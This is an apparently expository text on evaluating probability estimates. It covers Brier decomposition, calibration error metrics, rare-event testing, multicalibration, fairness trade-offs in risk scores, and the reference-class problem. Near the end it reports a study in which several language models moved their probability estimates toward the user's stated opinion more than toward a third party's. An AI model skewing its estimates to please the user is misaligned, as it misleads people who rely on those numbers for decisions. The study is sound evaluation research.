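Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

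The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' event rates are from the base rate. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The last term is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for anyone who forecasts these cases.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
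| A | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| C | 0.0322 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0997 |

B's resolution is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.10)², or 0.0225. C has the same resolution because it sorts the cases into the same groups. C's calibration error is 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.40)² + 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.025)². Nearly all of that error comes from the 200 cases with an 80% estimate.

A is calibrated but uninformative. An operator who received only A's estimates could not use them to choose which turbines to inspect. Simeone makes the same point in an example headed "Calibration is not accuracy", where a predictor that ignores its observations and reports the base rate is as calibrated as one that reports the true probabilities.

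C has the opposite fault. Its estimates are poorly calibrated, but it discriminates as well as B, meaning that it is as good at ranking cases with the event above cases without it. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.83 for both B and C, and 0.5 for A, the same as a coin toss. Although C matches B on AUC, its Brier score is worse than A's. Its estimates average 16.8% against a base rate of 10%, and its calibration slope is 0.54.

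C's miscalibration is easier to fix than A's lack of resolution. Replacing C's estimates of 80% with 40% and 1% with 2.5% turns C into B, and a developer can learn those replacements from past outcomes, a process called recalibration. Relabelling A's single estimate would not produce any resolution, which would require new information or better use of the existing information. C's miscalibration does not always cause harm either. At the turbine's threshold of 5%, B and C lead to identical decisions.

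Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. C is sharper than B because 80% and 1% are closer to certainty than 40% and 2.5%, but the outcomes don't justify the extra sharpness.

Meteorologists often convert a score into a skill score, which compares a forecaster with one who always reports the base rate. B's Brier score is 25% lower than A's, so B's skill score is 0.25, while C's is −0.11. Skill scores are easier to read than raw scores, but Gneiting and Raftery note that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. With the Brier skill score, what a forecaster can gain by reporting dishonestly becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

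The table cannot show how much a forecaster could improve on B. By the formula for a single case, B's score of 0.0675 is the average of (p − q)² plus the average of q(1 − q), but the data don't show the size of each part. A new sensor, like the bearing thermometer, might split the 200 cases at 40% into 80 that are certain to fail and 120 that are safe.

### Expected calibration error and its bins

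In machine learning, the most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It uses the same groups as the decomposition, but averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) |pₖ − oₖ|

A and B have an ECE of 0. C has an ECE of 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.092, so its estimates are off by 9.2 percentage points on average.

These forecasters report only one or two different values. A real monitor might report 4.17% for one turbine and 4.23% for the next and never repeat a value, which leaves each group with a single case. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose estimates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, each estimate is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so every gap is at least 1/3. The average gap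 is about 0.48 however large the sample, even though the true ECE is 0.

The usual remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of its cases in which the event occurred. The result depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a bin from 0% to 10% contains two equally large groups of turbines. One group has an estimate of 2% but fails 8% of the time, and the other has an estimate of 8% but fails 2% of the time. The bin's average estimate and failure rate are both 5%, so the measured gap is zero. With a threshold of 5%, the operator would still stop the safer turbines and run the more dangerous ones. Apart from sampling error, binning can hide miscalibration of this kind but cannot exaggerate it.

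The binned ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. Gopalan and Hu describe two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who gives both 50% is perfectly calibrated. If the estimates change to 49.9% for the first case and 50.1% for the second, the ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, because the two cases are now in separate groups. With an even number of equal bins, an edge falls at 50% and the binned ECE is also close to one half. With an odd number, both estimates share the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0. A developer could therefore move the binned ECE between nearly one half and 0 by adding one bin.

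Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate the ECE. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the observed rate in a bin differs from the average estimate by chance, and because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these differences add up instead of cancelling. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) proves that, for the squared version of the ECE, this bias is at most K/n, where K is the number of bins and n is the number of cases. For a calibrated forecaster with estimates spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is about K/(6n). With 1,000 cases and 10 bins, that is 0.0017, equivalent to every bin being off by 4 percentage points. With 100 bins, the equivalent error is 13 points. A reported ECE of 4% on a small test set may therefore be due entirely to chance, and two models' ECEs are comparable only if their testers used the same bins and a similar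 number of cases.

Testers can detect more of the real miscalibration by using more bins, but this also adds noise, so they compromise. A common choice is to set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of cases, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 100 for a million. Bairaktari and colleagues show that, with this choice, the error of the binned ECE for a calibrated forecaster shrinks at the same slow rate, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

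Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives a more exact limit for forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of days until a turbine fails. If such forecasts are calibrated, the actual number should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast range 10% of the time, in the next tenth 10% of the time, and so on, so the tester checks whether outcomes are spread evenly over the bins. To detect a total miscalibration of ε with n cases, the number of bins should be at most

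n²ε⁴ / (8z²)

where z depends on the error rate the tester accepts. If the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss may add up to 10%, z is 1.645. In Kipnis's example, 5,000 forecasts have errors that swing up and down 50 times across the range, with ε = 0.127. The formula allows 303 bins, which would reveal about 96% of the miscalibration. With 50 bins, each bin would contain exactly one full swing, and the miscalibration would vanish completely. With thousands of bins, it would drown in noise. The rule is helpful for choosing the finest bins a test set can support, but the tester still has to decide how small an error is worth finding.

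Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that any method of estimating the squared ECE from data can fail badly for some relation between estimates and outcomes. For a model whose estimates cover a range around 50%, the worst-case error is at least 0.125, no matter how many cases the tester collects. The proof relies on relations in which the event rate varies erratically between neighbouring estimates. Testers exclude these by assuming, for example, that turbines with estimates of 4.17% and 4.23% fail at nearly the same rate. This assumption is reasonable for most models.

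### Tests without bins

Several recent methods avoid bins. One sorts the cases by their estimates and keeps a running total of outcomes minus estimates. If the forecaster is calibrated, the total behaves like a random walk, moving up and down around zero. A long climb means the estimates in that stretch are too low, and a long fall means they are too high.

C's 800 cases at 1% contained 20 events instead of the expected 8, so the total rises to +12. The 200 cases at 80% contained 80 events instead of the expected 160, so the total falls to −68. If C's estimates were calibrated, the final total would have a standard deviation of about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a total of −68. The test statistic is either the walk's greatest distance from zero or the distance between its highest and lowest points.

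*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports experiments in which these statistics separated calibrated from miscalibrated models as samples grew, while the standard ECE did not. It adds that the absence of arbitrary settings is useful when a regulator checks compliance, since a developer can't improve the result by choosing convenient bins. However, according to *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), such tests detect miscalibration without giving an interpretable limit on its size. That paper's method provides a certified upper bound on the calibration error, but requires assumptions about how the event rate varies with the estimate.

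Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, also begins by sorting the cases. It then multiplies each case's error, y − p, by its neighbour's error and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same estimate but separate outcomes, so if the forecaster is calibrated, their errors are unrelated and the products average about zero. If the estimates in some region are too high, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, which makes their product positive. For C, with tied cases in random order, the average product should be about 0.032, which is the calibration error from the table.

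On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE, and it is only slightly lower unless the event rate fluctuates wildly. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. It was closer to their best estimate of the true value than the binned versions were. Ten bins worked for two of the models but not for the other two, and estimates stayed too high when the number of bins grew in proportion to the sample size. Their simulations gave the same result and are stronger evidence, because they could calculate the true value there, whereas the reference value for the reviews was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

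Another approach is to define calibration error so that small changes in the estimates have little effect on it. The ECE equals the largest average of w(p) × (y − p) over all weights w(p) between −1 and 1, including weights that flip abruptly from one estimate to the next. Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change gradually with p. When the estimates in Gopalan and Hu's example move from 50% to 49.9% and 50.1%, the smooth error stays close to zero. In general, it changes by at most twice the average change in the estimates, and it roughly measures how far a forecaster is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. C's smooth error is 0.077, a little below its ECE of 0.092, so C is still seriously miscalibrated by this milder measure.

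These metrics measure slightly different things, and none has every property a tester might want. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both settle to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster and limit the losses of everyone who treats the estimates as correct. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* also cites a 2025 empirical comparison that found the logarithmic and Brier scores to be better guides to calibration than binned ECE. Both scores mix calibration with resolution, so this finding makes the most sense when two versions of a model rank cases identically, as B and C do, because then the whole difference in Brier score comes from calibration.

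### Testing estimates of rare events

All of these methods require observed events, which may be rare in mission-critical work. If each of n independent cases has probability p of the event, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For rare events, the standard error relative to p is approximately 1/√(np), so relative precision depends on the expected number of events, np. A relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 events.

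| Estimate to check | Cases needed for a 20% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 5% (the turbine's threshold) | 475 |
| 1.96% (the threshold for Scania's trucks) | about 1,250 |
| 0.1% | about 25,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 25 million |

Even this check is rough. With a standard error of 20% of the rate, the 95% interval around an observed rate of 0.1% runs from about 0.06% to 0.14%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. All the cases must also have estimates close to the value being checked. A fleet of 25,000 turbines with estimates spread from 0.01% to 50% would provide little evidence about the accuracy of the estimates near 0.1%.

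Testers often see no events. If the true probability is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. After 1,000 turbine-weeks without a failure, the weekly risk could still be as high as 0.3%. Such a record is almost certain if the weekly risk is one in a million, but it would also occur about 13.5% of the time if the risk were 0.2%, so it rules out neither estimate. A single failure in the same period would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/n.

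So a tester can check the estimates that matter for the turbine and truck decisions with a few hundred or a few thousand cases near the threshold. For much rarer failures, testing enough cases becomes impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft and other systems where a software failure could kill people, with a requirement of at most one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years. One failure is also a very poor basis for an estimate. A test with no failures would have to run even longer, since the 3/n rule calls for three billion clean missions.

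As a shortcut, engineers can fix each bug they find, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line, but this has not helped much. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages of bug removal. If the extended line is right, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the target, and just finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. The line also may not stay straight that far beyond the data.

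The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure shrinks to about 1.3 years. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

Engineers answer that they can use what they know about a system's structure instead of testing it only as a whole. Suppose a system fails only if three parts all fail on the same mission, and each part fails on one mission in a thousand. If the failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion missions, but 25,000 missions are enough to estimate each part's failure rate reasonably well. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing life-critical systems so that a reliability model needs only a few components with simple interactions, and so that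 the design is simple enough for engineers to verify by mathematical proof.

The calculation is correct only if the three parts fail independently. If one mission in a million brings a lightning strike that disables all three, the true risk is a thousand times higher than the calculated one, and 25,000 test missions would have only a 2.5% chance of including such a strike. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence more readily for parts that wear out than for software. Teams that write separate versions of a program can make the same mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates.

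Simulation can also replace some of the trials. Suppose turbines fail only after the bearing overheats, which happens in one week out of 1,000, and 10% of overheated turbines fail. The weekly risk is then one in 10,000, and estimating it directly with a 20% relative standard error would take about 250,000 turbine-weeks. To the same precision, 225 simulator runs that each start with an overheated bearing would measure the 10%, and 25,000 real turbine-weeks would measure how often bearings overheat. Multiplying the two estimates gives the weekly risk with a relative standard error of about 28%. This needs about a tenth as many real observations, but the result depends on how well the simulator imitates an overheated turbine and on whether turbines can fail in any other way.

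Prior evidence can also lower the upper bound on a risk. If an older turbine model ran for 10,000 weeks without a failure and the new one has run for 1,000, pooling the records lowers the bound on the weekly risk from 0.3% to about 0.03%. If engineers think the designs differ enough that ten old weeks count as only one new week, the bound is 0.15%. The reduction depends on a judgement about how similar the turbines are, which the 1,000 new weeks can do little to test.

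The international safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar middle position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". An operator who receives an estimate of one in a billion should therefore ask for the reasoning behind it as well as the test record, because the record alone could not have produced that number.

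## Unbiased estimates: on average, across groups and across wordings

Probability estimates can be called "unbiased" in at least three senses. In the first, the errors average zero among all cases that receive the same estimate. In the second, they also average zero within each group of cases, such as women or coastal turbines. In the third, the estimate stays the same when someone rewords the question without adding information.

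### Errors that average out

In statistics textbooks, an estimator is unbiased if its average equals the true value. By that standard, even a calibrated monitor is biased if it lacks a bearing thermometer. It estimates 30% for every turbine with high vibration, which is too low for those with a hot bearing and too high for the rest.

The operator can't tell the two sets apart, so the errors need to average out across all the turbines with that estimate. In this first sense, "unbiased" means calibrated.

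A calibrated forecaster can look biased in hindsight. Forecaster B, who gave 200 cases an estimate of 40% and 800 cases 2.5%, was perfectly calibrated, but the 100 cases in which the event happened had an average estimate of only 32.5%. Similarly, an inquiry that examined only failed turbines would always find that the estimates had been too low, unless the monitor had been certain of every failure. A fair test has to group turbines by their estimates and include those that kept working.

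### Errors within groups

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 turbines a 4% chance of failing, and 400 of them fail. The estimates are calibrated across the fleet, and an operator who stops turbines only above 5% lets them all run. But 500 of the turbines stand on the coast, where salt corrodes the blades, and 100 of those (20%) fail, compared with about 3.2% of the 9,500 inland turbines. Each coastal turbine has an expected loss of 3.8 from running and 0.8 from stopping, so the operator makes the wrong choice for all 500. A calibration test on the whole fleet won't reveal this, because the slight overestimate for the inland turbines exactly balances the large underestimate for the coastal ones.

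Groups can differ in this way even when a model ranks their members equally well. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (Liou, Scott and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that five New York hospitals used to find malnourished patients. Its ability to rank patients did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, but its calibration did. Calibration differed more between women and men. The model overestimated risk for nearly everyone, and its estimates were off by an average of 24 percentage points for women and 15 for men.

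Recalibration reduced these gaps to one or two points, but it also lowered most of the estimates. The model then flagged 35% of malnourished patients instead of 75%, presumably because the cut-off for flagging a patient had not changed. A hospital that corrects biased estimates therefore needs to reconsider any cut-off it chose for the old estimates.

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed a requirement that rules out hidden errors like the one on the coast. Someone first chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap. The estimates are multicalibrated if

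P(y = 1 | p = v, case in g) = v

for every group g in the collection and every estimate v. Among coastal turbines with an estimate of 4%, for example, 4% must fail. The collection can be very large, such as every group that three yes-or-no questions about a turbine can pick out. In practice, the requirement allows a small error and leaves out groups that are too small to measure.

Multicalibration also rules out a forecaster who gives every turbine the base rate if the collection of groups includes one with a different failure rate.

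An imperfect model cannot be calibrated on every possible group. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) points out that one could define a group as all the cases the model gets wrong, and the model would not be calibrated on that group. Someone therefore has to decide which groups matter, and errors can go unnoticed in any group they leave out.

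### Finding and correcting the worst group

The original algorithm takes an existing model and repeatedly adjusts its estimates:

1. Divide each group into cells of cases with similar estimates, such as coastal turbines with estimates between 3% and 5%.
2. In each cell, compare the average estimate with the share of cases in which the event happened.
3. Choose a cell where the gap is larger than the tolerance, and shift all its estimates by the size of the gap.
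4. Repeat until no cell has a gap larger than the tolerance.

The average estimate for the coastal turbines rises from 4% to 20%. Some of these turbines may also belong to a group of old turbines. That group's average estimate then changes too, so the algorithm has to check it again.

This process must end, because every correction lowers the overall Brier score. Suppose a cell has an average estimate of p̄ and an event rate of o, and the algorithm adds δ = o − p̄ to every estimate in it. The average squared error in the cell changes by 2δ(p̄ − o) + δ², which equals −δ². If the cell contains a share w of all cases, the overall score falls by wδ². With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and cells that contain at least 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000004. The estimates for the 10,000 turbines start with a score of 0.0384, and the score cannot fall below zero,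 so the algorithm must stop within 9,600 corrections, though it would normally need far fewer.

This argument applies only to the data the algorithm uses. A correction fitted to noise will make the estimates worse on new cases. Hansen and colleagues note that the number of cases needed for a guarantee on new cases grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the tolerated error takes 16 times as many.

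### When multicalibration helps

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each, and measured the calibration error of the worst group. On tabular data such as census and bank records, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated for the groups too, and multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.01 or less. On a set of mortgage applications, it reduced that error by 0.03 to 0.07. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also reports one dataset where the original model had little error to correct, although adjustment generally reduced the error on the others.

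Models with poor overall calibration improved much more, but often with simpler methods. On a medical survey, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced the worst group's error for a naive Bayes model from 0.287 to 0.104. Isotonic regression, an ordinary recalibration method that fits a rising curve to the estimates without using group membership, reduced it to 0.122.

Multicalibration reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests on images and text. For one model that classified tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression, a simpler method, sometimes did better. For a model that detected toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration reduced it to 0.043. Multicalibration also requires data that could otherwise be used for training. On the mortgage applications, group calibration was best when 40% of the training data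 was held back, which lowered accuracy by about 2%.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from a newer algorithm used at Meta. Users specify features, such as age and country, but don't have to define groups. The algorithm fits decision trees to these features and the current estimates to find where the estimates are off. It then corrects them and repeats until they stop improving on a separate set of cases. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a large set of automatically generated groups. The original algorithm reduced it by 1.4% and increased it on four of the datasets.

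At Meta, the new algorithm significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter recalibration, on 24 of 27 models in live tests. On another 120 models, it improved the logarithmic score of 89% and the ECE of 86%. Both comparisons measured overall performance, so they are good evidence that the method is safe to use but weaker evidence that any group received fairer estimates. A developer with a small tabular dataset can reasonably start by checking the estimates for each group and trying ordinary recalibration. Multicalibration is more attractive when data are plentiful and gaps remain.

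### Calibration against equal error rates

A risk score can look unfair even when it is perfectly calibrated within each group. Suppose a court scores each defendant's risk of reoffending as either 10% or 60% and treats 60% as high risk. The scores are calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A 40% reoffend, and in group B 20% do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60% | 600 people, 360 reoffend | 200 people, 120 reoffend |
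| Score of 10% | 400 people, 40 reoffend | 800 people, 80 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 240/600 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 40/400 = 10% | 80/200 = 40% |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, is four times as high in group A as in group B. Reoffenders in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to be labelled low risk.

This pattern follows from the different base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the relation

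FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is here the group's base rate, and PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. In both groups above, PPV is 60%. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the formula can't give them the same pair of error rates, as long as PPV is below 100% and the label catches at least some reoffenders.

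Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that needs no cut-off. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. Call these two averages a and b, and a group's base rate μ. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its base rate, so

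μ = μa + (1 − μ)b, or μ(1 − a) = (1 − μ)b

If a is less than 1, then μ/(1 − μ) = b/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If a is 1, then b is 0 and the score predicts perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only with equal base rates or perfect prediction, and they can hold approximately only when one of these cases is close to true. In the worked example, the average score for reoffenders is 55% in group A and 40% in group B. For everyone else, it is 30% in group A and 15% in group B.

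These results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk, and concluded that the score was biased. Northpointe answered that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, and other researchers found the score well calibrated for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants in the data reoffended, so a score that met Northpointe's criterion could not have equal error rates for the two groups.

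Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration crucial for a risk tool, though they don't recommend one definition of fairness over another. If a score of 60% meant different things in the two groups, a judge would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by group. Chouldechova emphasises the harm from unequal error rates when a high score brings a harsher penalty. If a high-risk label added ten months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended would serve three months more on average than their counterparts in group B.

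A court could equalise the error rates by changing labels at random. If it treats 23% of group A's high scorers as low risk and 23% of group B's low scorers as high risk, the false positive and false negative rates are all about 31% in the two groups. The number of mistakes rises from 280 to 308 in group A and from 160 to 308 in group B. A person labelled high risk then has a 60% chance of reoffending in group A but only a 36% chance in group B.

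Error rates also depend on the cut-off, and therefore on the losses from each kind of error. Chouldechova cites estimates that the loss from missing a reoffender is 2.6 to more than 15 times the loss from a false alarm. A ratio of 2.6 puts the cut-off at 28%, between the two scores. A ratio of 15 puts it at about 6%, so the court would label everyone high risk and the error rates would be equal across groups, even though the scores had not changed.

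Anyone who compares an estimate with a threshold needs the estimates to be calibrated within each group. Whether error rates are equal is a separate question about how a policy distributes its mistakes, and a court can care about it without distorting the estimates. But group calibration doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If 20% of group B reoffend, a developer could give everyone in the group a score of 20%. Those scores would be calibrated, but a court with a higher threshold would miss every reoffender in the group. Better information about group B would fix this problem, but another calibration check wouldn't detect it.

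### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

All of these tests assume that the records match what happened. In the COMPAS debate, "reoffending" in practice meant being arrested again. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, at 40%, but the police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that is perfectly calibrated on arrests will overstate the difference between the groups, and no test on the same records can detect the error.

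Other records leave out some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the bank's database. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to the 600 who seem most reliable, of whom 30 default. If the other 400 had received loans, 100 of them would have defaulted. A model trained on the bank's records estimates a 5% risk for such an applicant, which is correct for the recorded loans but too low for the whole group, whose default rate would have been 13% if everyone had received a loan.

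The mistake becomes expensive when the bank replaces the officer with the model. If a default costs nine times the profit on a good loan, the bank should lend when the risk is below 10%. Because the model's estimate is 5%, the bank lends to all 1,000 applicants and loses an average of 0.3 units per loan, where one unit is the profit on a good loan. The officer's choices had earned 0.5 units per loan. The model had no data on what the officer learned in the interviews, just as the program trained on medical tests had no data on which patients looked ill.

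Such selection can also create a bias between groups. If officers lend to applicants from one district only when those applicants seem exceptionally reliable, the district's recorded default rate will be low, and the model will underestimate the risk of the district's other applicants. Multicalibration on the recorded loans would not correct this bias. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), the preprint of the multicalibration paper, distinguishes bias in the training data from bias that the analysis introduces, and addresses only the latter.

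Without further assumptions, the bank can learn very little from its records about the full set of applicants. Their default rate could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, to 43%, if all of them would have. Lending to 50 of the refused applicants, chosen at random, would narrow this range considerably. About 12 or 13 of the 50 would default, and the bank's expected loss would be 75 units.

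### The same question in other words

A language model receives its question as text, so irrelevant details of wording can also affect its estimate. One simple test is to ask about an event and its opposite. The probabilities that a turbine will fail and that it will not must add up to 100%. If a model gives 4% for failure and 90% for no failure, the second answer implies a 10% risk of failure. An operator who stops the turbine when the risk exceeds 5% would keep it running after the first answer but stop it after the second.

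Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, cite a 2025 study by Nafar and colleagues as evidence that language models can give conflicting answers to such pairs of questions. They also warn that a model may overestimate a patient's risk of disease just because the prompt lists some details as "unknown", so they fill these gaps with typical values.

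The negation test doesn't require outcome data, so engineers can run it on events too rare for a calibration test. If the two answers add up to 94%, their combined error is at least 6 points, whatever happens to the turbine. Passing the test proves little, since a model that always answers 50% passes it. Averaging the two implied risks, 4% and 10%, gives a coherent estimate of 7%, which may still be wrong.

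The opinion of the person asking is a harder case because it may be relevant. An operator who writes "I think this turbine will fail" may have heard a strange noise. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore asked language models for each probability in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with the opinion of a named third party who expected the outcome, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the user's opinion changes the estimate more than the third party's does, the model is responding to who holds the opinion.

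The questions covered how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shifts in log odds and also gives the user's extra effect in percentages.

| Model | Shift from a third party's opinion | Extra shift if the opinion is the user's | Extra shift applied to a 50% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
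| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

The extra shift was statistically significant for all six models. A log-odds shift as large as the larger Llama model's would raise a turbine's estimate from 4% to 7.2%, enough to change the operator's decision, while one as large as Claude Haiku 4.5's would raise it only to 4.3%. Stronger wording had more effect, with the larger Llama model's extra shift at 0.59 for "I think" and 0.86 for "I'm pretty sure". None of the six was among the most capable models of its time, so the figures may not apply to stronger ones. A user might know more than a stranger with a common first name, which could justify part of the extra shift. However, the prompts gave the models no reason to assume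 this.

Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model should have answered by applying Bayes' rule to its own other estimates. Overall, users' opinions moved some models closer to that answer and others further away. When a model had adjusted its estimate too little for the evidence, the user's opinion could correct it by accident. The same model's estimates will get worse when the user's opinion points the wrong way.

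Extra training reduced the bias but did not make the smaller Llama model ignore opinions. After training on its most consistent answers, the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third. When the researchers instead sampled each answer five times, the total effect rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

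A calibration test can also group cases by type of prompt. An engineer who records whether each prompt included the user's opinion can check whether 5% of the turbines with an estimate of 5% fail in each group. If users' opinions are informative, the estimates should differ between the two groups, and the engineer can tell only from outcomes whether they differ by the right amount.

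## Interpretable estimates: what the number means and where it comes from

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients with high blood pressure and 1,000 regular runners. Within ten years, 300 of the patients with high blood pressure and 100 of the runners had a stroke. A new patient has high blood pressure and runs every morning. Her estimated risk is 30% based on the first group and 10% based on the second, and both rates are correct. If the clinic should prescribe a drug whenever the risk is above 20%, her treatment depends on which group the doctor looks up.

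The two rates don't determine the rate for patients who belong to both groups. If 20 of the recorded patients had high blood pressure and also ran, anywhere from none to all 20 could have had a stroke without changing either total. If five did, the group's rate is 25%, but with only 20 patients the standard error is almost 10 percentage points, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to prescribe the drug. Adding the patient's age, diet and family history would shrink the group further, until it contained only the patient, whose own rate will turn out to be 0% or 100%.

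This is the reference-class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described in 1949. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group that still has enough records. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many records are enough or which detail to add first, so two clinics can follow it and report different risks for the same patient. A calibration test won't settle which group to use either, because a doctor who gives 30% to everyone with high blood pressure and one who gives 10% to every runner would both pass.

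### Whether a single case has a true probability

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, and that there is no further fact to find. A method consists of a choice of which features of a situation to consider and a rule that turns those features into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on records of women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to call this her own risk, as long as she didn't mean that the doctors had discovered a property of her body. Other doctors might have grouped her with different women, or used a different risk table for the same group, and given her a different number.

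Even gambling odds depend on what the gambler notices. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette results better than equal odds do, and used it in casinos, even though the numbers on a fair wheel seem equally likely as a matter of physics.

For Höltgen, probabilities are for predicting how many events in a set will occur. The clinic should therefore choose the method whose estimates add up to the right number of strokes among the patients it treats. A good record is evidence that a method will keep doing this. If a method's estimates are 20 points too high on average across a population, at most about 10% of the possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 5 points. With 500 cases, the figure is 0.4%. The argument requires that past and future cases come from the same population, which no calculation can guarantee.

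This account is least useful to someone making a single grave decision, such as choosing a cancer treatment. Höltgen concedes that nobody can expect calibration on such a small set. The method's record still gives the patient some reason to rely on the number, but Höltgen suggests that more caution may be appropriate than in a long series of small decisions.

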